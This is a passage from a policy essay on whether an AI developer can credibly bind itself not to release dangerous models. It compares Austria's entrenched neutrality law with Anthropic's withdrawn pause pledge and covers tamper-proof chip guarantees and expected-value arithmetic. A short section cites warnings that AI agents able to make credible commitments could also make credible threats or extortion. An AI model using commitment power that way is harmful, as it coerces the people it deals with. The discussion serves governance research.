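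The closest work on AI concerns a government. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Their main worry is that AI may make breaking the promise so rewarding that a penalty considered heavy today could seem trivial to whoever controls the system. They conclude that a credible promise is difficult if everyone is certain that the United States will gain such power, but more feasible if adversaries are unsure, because the promise then only has to make them confident enough not to start a war. The rival in the example is in a similar position, since it needs 60% confidence rather than certainty.

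Patell and Guest also explain why some expensive gestures prove little. Money that a state has already spent is gone whether or not it keeps its promise. A state planning to break the promise would spend it too, because it has even more to gain from keeping its adversaries calm. Similarly, a developer that pays for a great deal of safety research may do some good, but the spending adds no penalty for a later release. Patell and Guest warn that intentions can change when new people take over or when the same people acquire more power. Entrenchment helps here because successors inherit the rule even if they don't share the founders' views. Among other measures, Patell and Guest propose a law ensuring that the president consults Congress before using force against a foreign state. They expect any single measure to be inadequate and recommend combining several.

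### Austria's steps, taken by a developer

A developer could copy Austria's procedure fairly closely.

| Austria in 1955 | A developer |
|---|---|
| Promised never to join a military alliance or allow foreign bases | Promises to give no outsider access to a defined kind of model until a named body has cleared it |
| Passed the law in its own parliament, outside the State Treaty | Adopts the pledge by its own decision, outside any contract |
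| Required two thirds of the votes cast for repeal | Requires two thirds of a wider body, or an outsider's consent, for repeal |
| Sent the law to every state with which it had diplomatic relations | Sends the text to rivals, regulators, investors and large customers |
| Asked those states to recognise its neutrality | Asks the recipients to reply in writing that they accept the pledge and are relying on it |

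The short prohibition makes a breach easy to see. Schelling argues that any visible loophole weakens a commitment, and that people should attach commitments to overt acts even if this makes the line somewhat arbitrary. "No access for outsiders" meets that standard much better than "no unsafe deployment", which leaves the developer to decide what is unsafe. He also thinks precise numbers make poor stopping places. A union can hold out for $2, or for the principle of profit sharing, but hardly for $2.07½. A pledge that covers models above a set amount of training computation has the same problem, because a later board can always ask why the limit should not be ten per cent higher. Austria's two bans contain no numbers. A developer may be unable to avoid using a number, but it could adopt a threshold from a public standard it does not control.

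Acting alone lets the developer start without waiting for its rivals to agree. No partner can then release the developer in return for a favour, as the third party could release Schelling's house buyer. An agreement among competitors to keep products off the market may also break competition law. But a company's own decision adds little credibility by itself, as Google showed when it dropped its weapons pledge.

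Most of the pledge's credibility has to come from the repeal rule. The rule involves people who may disagree with the board. It also makes repeal take time, because the company has to call a meeting and hold a vote, and this gives rivals some warning that the pledge may be about to end.

Formal notice ensures that the people whose behaviour the pledge is meant to change know about it. Schelling calls a commitment a needless surrender of flexibility if the other side cannot see and understand it. Notice also fixes the wording on a known date, so the company cannot later change the pledge by quietly editing a web page. However, Patell and Guest point out that a government announcing new limits on AI weapons may lead its adversaries to think such weapons are close. A developer that formally promises not to release a certain kind of model may likewise convince its rivals that it is about to build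 one, and they may speed up their own work.

The request for recognition creates a record of who is relying on the pledge. Austria made its request only after the law was in force, so no foreign government could block the law by withholding an answer. A polite acknowledgement commits the sender to nothing and has almost no value. The replies become valuable when they contain something the developer would lose by breaking its pledge, such as a rival's own pledge or a customer's long-term order. In the English bargain, Parliament similarly paid the king as well as restraining him.

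### Chips that hold their owner to a rule

A developer might also bind itself without relying on law. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor. This *guarantee processor* would have access to all the data and instructions entering and leaving the chip. It could sign statements about what the chip had done and block any operation that broke a set of rules. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys, and its makers could also design it to disable the chip permanently.

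Petrie and colleagues call one use of the design a binding commitment. The owner sets rules for the devices for a fixed term and cannot revoke them until the term ends. The devices can prove to outsiders that the commitment is in place. The parties would agree to renew early, to avoid a gap between terms and to give the others some warning if one party failed to renew. A suitable rule for a non-deployment pledge would allow models above a certain size to run only on approved devices with particular safeguards switched on.

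Two rivals might each want the other to go first. Petrie and colleagues suggest they take turns, each binding some of its devices at a time. Schelling had the same idea in 1956. If two people each agree to give the Red Cross a million dollars on condition that the other does, both are tempted to cheat. If they split the gifts into many small ones, neither risks more than one instalment.

A founder with most of the votes could not undo a pledge entrenched this way, and nobody would have to go to court to enforce it. But nobody could make an exception either, so a mistaken rule would stay in force until the term ended. A fixed term limits the damage, but rivals would know when the promise may lapse.

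Petrie and colleagues say that strong physical security and good verification methods for these devices could take several years to develop. The devices also could not detect how people used the results of a computation, so they could not distinguish someone looking for a software flaw to repair it from someone planning to exploit it. And the commitment would apply only to the chips that carried it, so a developer with enough ordinary chips elsewhere could break its promise on those, unless outsiders could account for all its hardware.

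Petrie and colleagues write mainly about agreements between states. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also considers developers that adopt such mechanisms voluntarily, under pressure from customers or investors. Patell and Guest describe a cruder method that needs less new technology, in which the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. A company could do something similar, but it would have to put enough chips at risk to outweigh whatever it stood to gain from a release.

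### Whether the same power would serve threats

Schelling's essay is mostly about gaining an advantage over someone, and the house buyer makes his bet to push down the seller's price. Hammond and colleagues, who are concerned mainly with AI agents, warn that anyone able to make credible commitments may also be able to make credible threats. Commitment can also make extortion more effective, since ransomware victims are more likely to pay an attacker who can guarantee to restore their data. If the law let companies bind themselves irrevocably, one might commit to matching every rival's release within a week, regardless of its safety test results.

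The reply is that a pledge of restraint threatens nobody, because the developer demands nothing and promises no harm to anyone who ignores it. Some customers go without a product they would have liked, but they had no claim to it. A legislature could also let companies entrench promises not to do something, while refusing to enforce entrenched promises to act. Hammond and colleagues similarly suggest deciding which kinds of commitment AI agents may make, and where.

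This reply works for an unconditional pledge, which is the kind a rival can most easily exploit by releasing alone. A developer could protect itself by promising to hold back only as long as its rival does. But Schelling shows that a conditional commitment can be both a promise and a threat. The developer would be promising to hold back if its rival does, and threatening to release its own model if the rival releases one. If the models are dangerous, carrying out that threat would make everyone less safe, including the developer.

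Under a milder condition, a rival's release would lower the threshold for repeal from two thirds to a simple majority. The developer would not be committed to releasing anything, and the rival would know that releasing first would make the pledge much easier to drop. The developer would need to define a rival's release precisely, though, or a board that wanted to drop the pledge could count almost any product launch as one.

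## The case against binding a developer in advance

For more than two years, Anthropic had a pledge to stop building stronger models whenever its safeguards fell behind. A clause let it relax the pledge if a rival behaved carelessly. Anthropic never used the clause and instead withdrew the pledge in February 2026. The employee who had led the change argued that the company should not have seemed to bind itself at all.

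### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework that contained the promise, on 19 September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels and matched each level to a degree of model capability. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the central commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever Anthropic's ability to build models exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures.

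The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had a narrow exception. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to prevent it. Version 2.0, of October 2024, widened the exception a great deal. Anthropic could lower its own safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. The ground for this was that Anthropic would be adding little to the danger, and it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate. The wider exception is more likely to apply, because having a less careful rival a few months behind is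 close to normal in the industry, while the emergency described in the first version might never come.

Anthropic did not need an outsider's consent to change its scaling policy. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes and the board approves them. The board must consult the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust but does not need its agreement.

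Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the promise to pause. The old policy had in effect promised to protect the weights of more capable models against state-level thieves, and the new version made this a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards, which are mainly meant to stop people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals did. It also kept an anonymous channel for staff to report violations and a yearly outside check on whether it had followed its own procedures. It added a Risk Report, due every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals that it expressly does not treat as hard commitments.

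| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Promise to pause, with an exception for extreme emergencies |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Wider exception for careless rivals; longer intervals between tests |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New thresholds; no more duty to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
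| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No promise to pause; Risk Reports and Roadmap added |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Trust can demand outside review of Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | New threshold for automated research; fewer staff see unredacted reports |

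Anthropic withdrew the promise before it needed to. In the introduction to its current policy, Anthropic describes a situation in which one developer pauses while careless ones continue, and concedes that this "has not yet arisen".

### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky helped METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI, develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, and he joined Anthropic full time in January 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says that having one company pause alone was never a main goal. He wanted companies to work faster on safeguards to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard they had declared, and he wanted to try out practices that governments might later require. METR's original proposal also had an escape clause, which would have required a developer using it to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its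 work was no longer safe.

Karnofsky thinks a rigid commitment helps only if the company has foreseen the future well enough to choose the right one. Otherwise, it gets in the way of doing the right thing. His main example is security. People generally took Anthropic's old policy to mean that the company would have to protect its model weights from state-backed hackers once its models reached certain capabilities. Its leaders thought this was reasonably likely to happen within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to provide that protection in time except by halting development, perhaps for years, or by doing something nearly as drastic. There were also smaller misjudgements. For example, in a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) found that the policy had called for a sixfold safety margin between tested models and dangerous ones, which the company's tests could not measure with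 any confidence.

The security example is only a weak reason against making pledges binding. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says he told Anthropic employees for years that no company could meet that standard without drastic measures, and that they dismissed him. If an outsider with an amateur's background in computer security could see the problem, Anthropic could have found it by asking more widely before it promised anything. The example does give developers a reason to draft pledges more carefully.

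Karnofsky's second complaint is that the promise distorted the company's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have forced Anthropic to slow down or stop, so he felt enormous pressure to find that it had not, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. The promise also led staff to concentrate on a few conspicuous security measures, such as limiting how fast data could leave the company's network, and he worries that they neglected duller improvements that would have protected against more kinds of attack.

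Later events give this complaint some support. One threshold in the current policy is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, if AI's own contribution to research plausibly explains much of the increase. In August 2026 Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) adds that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures, although most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed. The old policy had a similar threshold, which called for security that Karnofsky thought Anthropic could hardly reach without pausing. Under that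 policy, a difference of 0.03 in an estimate might have determined whether the company could go on training.

Under the new policy, crossing the threshold brings more monitoring, more security research and outside review. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models. It might have waited for firmer evidence if crossing the threshold had required a pause. But it made the announcement in a filing for its first public sale of shares, where a company can face lawsuits for leaving out a serious risk, so the milder policy may not be the only reason for the announcement.

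Karnofsky's last main point is that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity, and that a firmer pledge would not restrain them. He does not expect a pause to alarm governments either. A company stops being able to show that its model is safe well before it can convince other people that the model is dangerous. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, despite a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky believes that a company pausing between those two points would look deluded and would help its competitors raise money and recruit staff.

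Anthropic has since slowed down voluntarily. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve alignment. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

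Karnofsky can fairly point out that Anthropic chose caution when it saw a reason to, without a binding promise. The delay is also evidence against the idea that a leading developer would lose too much by slowing down alone. But nobody outside the company could have relied on the delay in advance, so it gave rivals no reason to hold back before it began. Anthropic can also end it at any time.

Karnofsky sees value in public targets. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to *jailbreak* (trick into ignoring their safeguards), because the goal was ambitious but achievable. The Roadmap follows that model. One of its goals was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders Anthropic pays to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal on 6 October 2026,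 almost three months early. That is encouraging, but meeting a goal that suits the company's interests is poor evidence of how it would treat one that required it to give up a product launch.

### Binding people who disagree

Karnofsky objects to the idea that the policy was a way of "binding ourselves to the mast", as Ulysses did. Elster later came to doubt that the Ulysses story fits constitutions. He worried that constitution-makers mostly bind other people, and he pointed out that only foreign powers and international institutions can hold a society to its rules from outside. The second point carries less weight for a company, which has courts and a legislature above it.

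Waldron's *Law and Disagreement* (1999) raises an objection that is harder to answer, against comparing a constitution to Ulysses tied to the mast. Ulysses knows beforehand that the Sirens' song will derange him, so his crew can safely ignore what he shouts. But a later majority that wants to change a constitutional rule has usually thought about the question and come to a different view, often one that many people already held when the earlier majority voted. Blocking the change settles a live disagreement in favour of the side that won the earlier vote.

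A developer's later board might reverse a pledge because a rival's launch has frightened it into a decision it would once have condemned, or because it knows more than its predecessors did. Anthropic's reversal fits both descriptions. In its policy, the company attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which a developer that pauses alone falls behind. Karnofsky puts learning from design flaws first, and says he considers both accounts honest. A two-thirds rule would have obstructed the change equally whether it came from fear or from new knowledge, unless the people voting could tell the difference.

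People who disagree with an entrenched pledge can leave a company more easily than they can leave a state. Shareholders can sell, employees can resign, and anyone who joins later can read the pledge first. This answers much of Waldron's objection for members of the company, but not for the public, who would bear the consequences if the pledge were mistaken or broken and have no vote on whether it is made or kept.

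### What other people had built on the promise

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy. Habryka says that its employees nevertheless told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange in which Evan Hubinger, one of those employees, rebuked a critic for saying that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would actually pause. Hubinger has since replied that he was describing the policy's conditions for a pause, not promising that Anthropic would never change them. His critics find this unconvincing because the original question was about what Anthropic would actually do.

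Habryka and Mowshowitz complain that other people had acted on Anthropic's old policy. Some decided to work for the company or support it because of what it had pledged. Habryka adds that much of the talent in AI safety went into testing models for dangerous abilities, on the theory that a bad result would trigger a pause. He also met people who favoured a race with China partly because they believed Anthropic's promise to keep its weights safe from Chinese hackers. Neither writer argues that Anthropic should have paused merely because it had said it would, and Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks the company was right to abandon it.

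These losses remain even when the decision to withdraw is correct, and they make the next promise harder to believe. Mowshowitz now treats Anthropic's commitments as statements of intent, and has said he will publicly admit he was wrong if the company makes a long and costly pause. It is unclear whether a six-week pause would qualify. Habryka argues against treating such policies as experiments, because a company cannot find out which firm commitments work by making them and then changing them.

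It is less clear whether the reversal harmed Anthropic much. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people have signed a statement, published the day before the company's initial public offering in November, that criticises its risk-taking. The offering still raised more than $81 billion, a record. Investors might have paid more had Anthropic kept its promise, but it is hard to believe that fear of their reaction would have stopped the board.

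Williams and Freund, of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, at first disliked Anthropic's decision to drop its promise but came to view it more favourably. They compare three options: Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the third, because the second would have tempted the company to argue that it was adding little to the danger even when it was adding a lot, and because they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They still think Anthropic could have bound itself to more than it did, such as minimum staffing or spending on its safety goals, or a board vote before it deployed any model above a certain capability.

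In their comparison, they assume that Anthropic could drop the promise on its own. Entrenchment would have removed that option or made it much harder, leaving the company with the two options they like less unless a wider body agreed to release it from the promise.

### How sure a developer would have to be

Suppose entrenching a pledge is worth 15 if the pledge turns out to be right, counting the benefit to the developer and to everyone else. If it turns out to be wrong, so that keeping it does more harm than dropping it, entrenchment costs 40. Let $q$ be the chance that it is wrong. Entrenchment beats an ordinary revisable policy when

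$$15(1-q) > 40q, \quad \text{that is, when } q < \frac{15}{55} \approx 0.27.$$

So the developer should entrench the pledge only if it estimates the chance of error at below about 27%. The figures for harm and benefit are invented, and only their ratio affects this limit. If a mistake did no more harm than a success did good, the developer could accept a 50% chance of error. If the harm were 100, the limit would fall to 13%.

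The chance of error also grows with time. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that new evidence or a change in the industry makes a sound pledge harmful, and that the loss is the full 40 whenever this happens.

| Length of commitment | Chance that the pledge goes wrong | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% | 9.5 |
| 2 years | 19% | 4.6 |
| 3 years | 27.1% | 0.1 |
| 4 years | 34.4% | −3.9 |

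On these numbers, a developer should bind itself for about three years at most. Anthropic's promise lasted two years and five months before the company decided it had been a mistake. One case cannot establish a rate, but 10% a year does not look pessimistic for detailed safety rules in this industry.

The calculation so far applies to a pledge that cannot be lifted, but Austria's neutrality law can be. Suppose a wider body would release the developer from half of its mistaken pledges. The expected loss from a mistake falls to 20, and the developer can accept a 43% chance of error. But the body will sometimes release the developer from sound pledges too. If that reduces the benefit of a sound pledge from 15 to 10, the acceptable chance of error falls to 33%. Most of the advantage of a two-thirds rule over an absolute one therefore depends on whether the voters can recognise a mistake.

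### Expiry dates, conditions and narrow pledges

An expiry date is the obvious fix, since it ends a mistaken pledge even if nobody has managed to correct it. But the table overstates the value of short commitments, because it assumes that one year of restraint is worth as much as four. A rival that needs eighteen months to build its next model gains little reassurance from a pledge that ends in twelve. If a one-year pledge earned only 5 in trust, its expected value would fall from 9.5 to 0.5, unless the shorter term also made mistakes less harmful.

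A notice period would work better. The developer could drop its pledge by an ordinary decision, but the decision would take effect only a year later. Rivals would always have a year's warning, and a mistaken pledge would last no more than a year after the board recognised the mistake. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a competitor would benefit considerably from knowing that the pledge would hold for another year. However, a nervous board could give notice immediately and keep renewing it as a precaution. Anthropic has adopted a much shorter, experimental wait. When a model advances the frontier, the company waits 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Even if that wait were binding, two weeks would be too short for a rival to plan around.

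Conditions that depend on rivals protect a developer from being the only one to hold back, but they tend to weaken the pledge more than they appear to, as changes to Anthropic's policy show. Version 2.0 required Anthropic to hold back unless it found that a rival was being careless. In an appendix to the current version, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second case, it need only delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. Anthropic may therefore go ahead when the evidence is unclear, which version 2.0 did not allow.

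The evidence about competitors will usually be unclear. Karnofsky says that Anthropic finds it very hard to learn what safeguards its competitors have, or even what models they are using internally, and he defends the vague wording for that reason. But if two companies adopted the same clause, each could go on building because it lacked proof about the other, even if both would prefer to stop. An outside inspector with access to both could provide that proof. Without one, each developer decides for itself whether its promise applies, which leaves it nearly as free as a company that has promised nothing.

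A narrow pledge is less likely to be wrong. A developer could choose one as plain as Austria's two bans, such as the board vote that Williams and Freund suggest. If such a pledge did 6 units of good when right and 4 units of harm when wrong, entrenching it would do more good than harm on average even with a 59% chance of error. The developer would also have less reason to want to be released from it. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and the company has since begun working with some.

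A pledge that requires little sacrifice gives a rival little reason to change its own plans. It may also not address the danger at all. For example, a ban on giving outsiders access to a model is easy to check, but the threshold that Anthropic announced it had met in November concerns AI that speeds up the company's own research, and that research could continue under the ban.

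## Whether law or circumstance kept Austria neutral

Austria has joined no military alliance and allowed no foreign base on its soil since 1955. A developer that wants to copy its neutrality law should first ask how much the law contributed to this. A sceptic would say that Austria stayed out of alliances because neutrality served its interests, and would have done so even if repealing the law had not required a two-thirds majority in parliament.

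### Why the two-thirds rule may not have mattered

Until 1989 Austria lay between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, and an alliance with either would have alarmed the other. Its governments therefore had reason to stay neutral even without a constitutional law. Finland and Sweden also stayed out of both alliances throughout the Cold War, though neither had promised to do so in its constitution.

By the time the Cold War ended, Austrians had grown fond of neutrality. Ferst, Szvircsev Tresch and colleagues (2026), in *Einstellungen zur Neutralität und zur NATO in Österreich und der Schweiz*, report that any large party that questioned it met fierce public criticism and backed down. Neutrality also made Vienna a convenient home for international organisations, and the Social Democrat Muna Duzdar partly credited it for Austria's election to the UN Security Council (Nationalrat minutes, 11 June 2026).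 A party that ended neutrality would lose votes and reduce the country's influence, which is reason enough to keep it.

The best evidence for doubting that the law kept Austria neutral is that two parties could have repealed it whenever they agreed to. The People's Party and the Socialists together held more than two thirds of the lower house in every parliament from 1955 to 1994, and they readily passed constitutional laws for much smaller purposes. After the Constitutional Court struck down limits on the number of taxi licences in the 1980s, parliament restored them by giving them constitutional rank, which protected them from the court. Constitutional provisions piled up in ordinary statutes until parliament repealed or downgraded hundreds of them in 2008.

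The two old parties no longer hold two thirds of the seats between them, but four parties together do. In the 2024 election the three governing parties (the People's Party, the Social Democrats and the liberal NEOS) won 110 of the 183 seats, and the Greens won 16. Their combined 126 seats are four more than they would need to repeal the neutrality law with every member present. The Freedom Party's 57 members could not block them, and would fall four short of the 61 needed to force a referendum. The Nationalrat's minutes (2026) show that on 11 June constitutional provisions in a government bill won two thirds without the Freedom Party's support. The four parties could legally end neutrality, so something other than the law must be holding them back.

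Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, who compare constitutions across countries, came to a similar view of amendment rules in general. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015), they found that the formal difficulty of amending a constitution is a poor predictor of how often a country amends it. The country's habits, measured by how often it had amended its previous constitution, were a better predictor. Ginsburg and Melton called the underlying attitude an "amendment culture".

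Austria fits the finding, since its amendment rule looks strict but it amends its constitution constantly. But the finding is about whole constitutions on average, and politicians may treat a single provision differently. Austria has amended its constitution many times since 1955 without changing a word of the neutrality law. A rule's strictness is also hard to measure from its wording, because a two-thirds majority is much harder to reach when five parties share the seats than when two allied parties hold nearly all of them.

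### What Austrians like about neutrality

The Austrian defence ministry has asked the same questions for several years. Ipsos' *Österreichische Sicherheitspolitik im Trend* (2025) gives the latest results, from residents aged 15 and over.

| Fieldwork | Sample | Austria should stay neutral | Austria should engage in NATO on security and defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 September to 9 October 2023 | 1,406 | 74% | 19% |
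| 26 August to 29 September 2024 | 1,400 | 76% | 24% |
| 5 August to 3 October 2025 | 1,500 | 75% | 22% |

The margin of error in 2025 was up to 2.5 percentage points, so support for neutrality has not measurably changed. Engaging in NATO can also mean something short of joining it. In a 2024 Gallup poll on NATO membership, cited by Defense News, less than a quarter of respondents were in favour of joining and 74% wanted to keep neutrality.

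Austrian support for neutrality changed little after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Among citizens aged 16 and over, Ferst and colleagues put average support at 77% for 2019 to 2022 and 76% for 2023, with about 1,300 people in each yearly sample. They describe the earlier average as pre-war, although the 2022 interviews took place in the summer, after the invasion. When they adjust for age, sex, education and politics, they find a slight fall after the invasion. In Switzerland, support fell from an average of 97% to 90%.

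Fewer than half of Austrians seem to think that neutrality keeps them safe. More than 9,000 people have answered the University of Innsbruck's foreign policy survey in three waves since 2023, according to AUSSDA's *Neutrality and defence* (2025). *Österreichs Ja-aber-Neutralität* (Huber, 2026) reports that about 80% of respondents consider neutrality part of the national identity, but just under half think it protects the country from wars, and only a third think it protects against an attack. In VOL.AT's *Neutrality for Many Part of Austrian Identity*, Martin Senn, who leads the survey, calls neutrality an essential part of the story Austrians tell about who they became after 1945 and 1955. Younger people connect neutrality with that story less often.

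Few Austrians have the text of the law in mind. When Ipsos asked respondents to define neutrality in their own words, 19% mentioned staying out of conflicts militarily, and only 4% mentioned the bans on alliances and foreign troops. The law also commits Austria to defending its neutrality, but 60% of respondents said they would not take up arms if the country were attacked.

Public attachment to neutrality is broad but prompts little action. In 1996, 358,156 people, or 6.21% of eligible voters, signed a popular initiative to keep neutrality. Another initiative in 2000, which called for a new vote on EU membership partly because of neutrality, collected 193,901 signatures.

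These figures support the sceptic, but they also make law and circumstance harder to separate. Austria's national holiday falls on 26 October, the anniversary of the vote on the neutrality law. About sixty years of holidays have presumably made neutrality more popular, and Austria would hardly have created a holiday for a press statement by the foreign minister. The law may have worked slowly, by giving people something to identify with, even if politicians seldom had to consider whether they had the votes to repeal it. Nobody knows how much of the 75% comes from this.

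A developer could not expect anything similar. The nearest equivalent is its staff and customers' loyalty to a pledge, and that did not stop Google from dropping its promise on weapons.

### How the promise shrank

Austria stayed neutral but repeatedly reduced what neutrality required. It began within two months of the vote, when it joined the UN, whose members must carry out the Security Council's binding decisions. These can include sanctions against a country at war. According to Tichy, Austria argued that such decisions did not bind it where they conflicted with its neutrality, because the Council's members had accepted its neutral status. The Council was so often deadlocked during the Cold War that nobody seriously tested this argument.

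After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Council authorised force to drive Iraq out. Austria could no longer avoid the question, and it changed its position. It now held that force authorised by the Council did not count as war for the purposes of neutrality, so it owed Iraq no neutral treatment. Austria reinterpreted the law without amending the constitution, so the two-thirds rule did not apply.

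Tichy defines war, in the legal sense, as an armed conflict between states in which all peaceful relations break off and at least one side means to use force comprehensively. States that fight each other often keep some relations going, and most armed conflicts today involve at least one party that is not a state. Under this definition, a promise to stay out of every future war covers far fewer conflicts than most readers would expect.

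### The override that left the text alone

Austria's neutrality was reduced most when the country joined the European Union in 1995. The neutrality law has the same rank as Austria's main constitutional text. When rules of equal rank conflict, lawyers apply the later one and prefer a specific rule to a general one. A new constitutional provision can therefore cancel part of an older law without mentioning it. Austrian lawyers call this *partial override* material derogation.

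Parliament added such a provision, Article 23f, to the main text as part of the legislation for joining the EU. It provides for Austria to take part in the EU's common foreign and security policy, including measures that restrict or stop trade with other countries. After the EU's Amsterdam treaty of 1997, parliament extended the article to peacekeeping and to combat missions in crisis management, including missions to impose peace. The article became 23j after the Lisbon treaty took effect in 2009. The text of the neutrality law has not changed since 1955.

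If the EU decided to send troops without a UN mandate to stop a war between two countries outside it, the 1955 law alone would require Austria to refuse, because it would be entering someone else's war. But Article 23j covers such missions and is the later rule, so Austria may take part. According to *Neutrality, NATO and the Demos*, most constitutional lawyers accept this result, and one of them, Theo Öhlinger, extends it to supplying weapons to a country at war.

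The override also changed who decides. For a mission like this one, the Austrian government can vote yes in Brussels only on condition that it completes the procedure at home, which requires the agreement of the lower house's Main Committee, where the governing parties normally have a majority. A government and its own supporters can therefore authorise a mission that would have needed a two-thirds majority in parliament without Article 23j.

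The original article and its extension each required a two-thirds majority, as would repealing the neutrality law. Parliament passed both but has never tried to repeal the law, so the formal rule cannot explain the difference. Repeal would have started a public argument about national identity, while few people noticed an article about the EU's foreign policy. This is a strong point for the sceptic, and it also shows that judging a pledge by whether its text is still in force can mislead.

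Austrians did have some say, since they approved EU membership in a 1994 referendum, when the common foreign policy already existed. But they never voted on the policy's later extension to combat missions, which needed no referendum because it was not a total revision of the constitution.

IMI's *Österreichs bröckelnde Neutralität* (2026), a critical study from a German anti-militarist research group, quotes the lawyer Peter Hilpold's view that the EU's foreign policy has largely removed the foundation of Austria's neutrality. ÖGfE (2026), an Austrian society for European policy, takes the milder view that the law is formally clear about alliances and foreign troops but leaves politicians room to interpret the rest. The surviving obligations Tichy lists include the bans on alliances and bases, the duty of defence, and a duty to stay out of wars that neither the UN nor the EU has approved.

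So Austria has kept its specific promises better than its general one. Precise wording probably helped, because a government that joined NATO could not plausibly claim it was only interpreting the ban on alliances. But NATO membership is also unpopular in Austria, and it is unclear from the record whether the wording or public opinion mattered more.

Even the scope of the ban on alliances is disputed, because the EU obliges its members to help each other if attacked. Tichy reads the EU treaty's allowance for neutral states as letting Austria give whatever help is compatible with its neutrality. Bußjäger thinks Austria's constitution lets it stay neutral when a fellow member is attacked but no longer requires it to, because it would be contradictory if Austria could fight in distant EU missions but not defend another member.

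A developer could guard against a silent override by requiring any later provision that limits the pledge to amend the pledge's own text. Germany's constitution has such a rule for its own amendments. Such a rule would not have stopped Austria's two-thirds majorities from making an exception, but it would have forced them to write it into the neutrality law, where voters might have seen it.

### Austria and the war in Ukraine

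Austrian parties all say they support neutrality, but they have disagreed throughout the war in Ukraine about what it forbids. The current dispute concerns a €90 billion EU loan to Ukraine, to which Austria contributes indirectly. In the June debate Markus Tschank, of the Freedom Party, called this contribution paying for a war by the back door. His colleague Michael Schilchegger later said that refusing money to every side in a war was one of a neutral state's cardinal duties.

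The other parties answered that neutrality is a military matter. Wolfgang Gerstl, of the People's Party, said Austria sends no weapons to countries at war and takes no part in the fighting. Duzdar pointed out that every neutral state in the EU had supported the loan. She found it absurd that the Freedom Party took Hungary, Slovakia and Czechia as its models, since all three belong to NATO. Nikolaus Scherak, of NEOS, added that Switzerland also lends to Ukraine, and that the Hague rules on neutrality do not cover economic relations.

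Scherak went slightly too far, because the Hague Convention of 1907 on neutrality in land war does mention loans. It permits loans from private people but doesn't mention loans from states, and some lawyers infer that a neutral state may not lend. On that reading, the Freedom Party has a respectable argument under the law of neutrality. Its position is weaker under the Austrian constitution, because Article 23j lets the government support joint EU measures that the neutrality law might otherwise forbid.

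Neutrality has still affected what Austria does. When the EU began paying for weapons for Ukraine in 2022, Austria abstained without blocking the other members. If most lawyers are right about Article 23j, the constitution did not require it to abstain. The government may have acted from conviction, habit or fear of the voters, and the sceptic would count all of these as circumstance.

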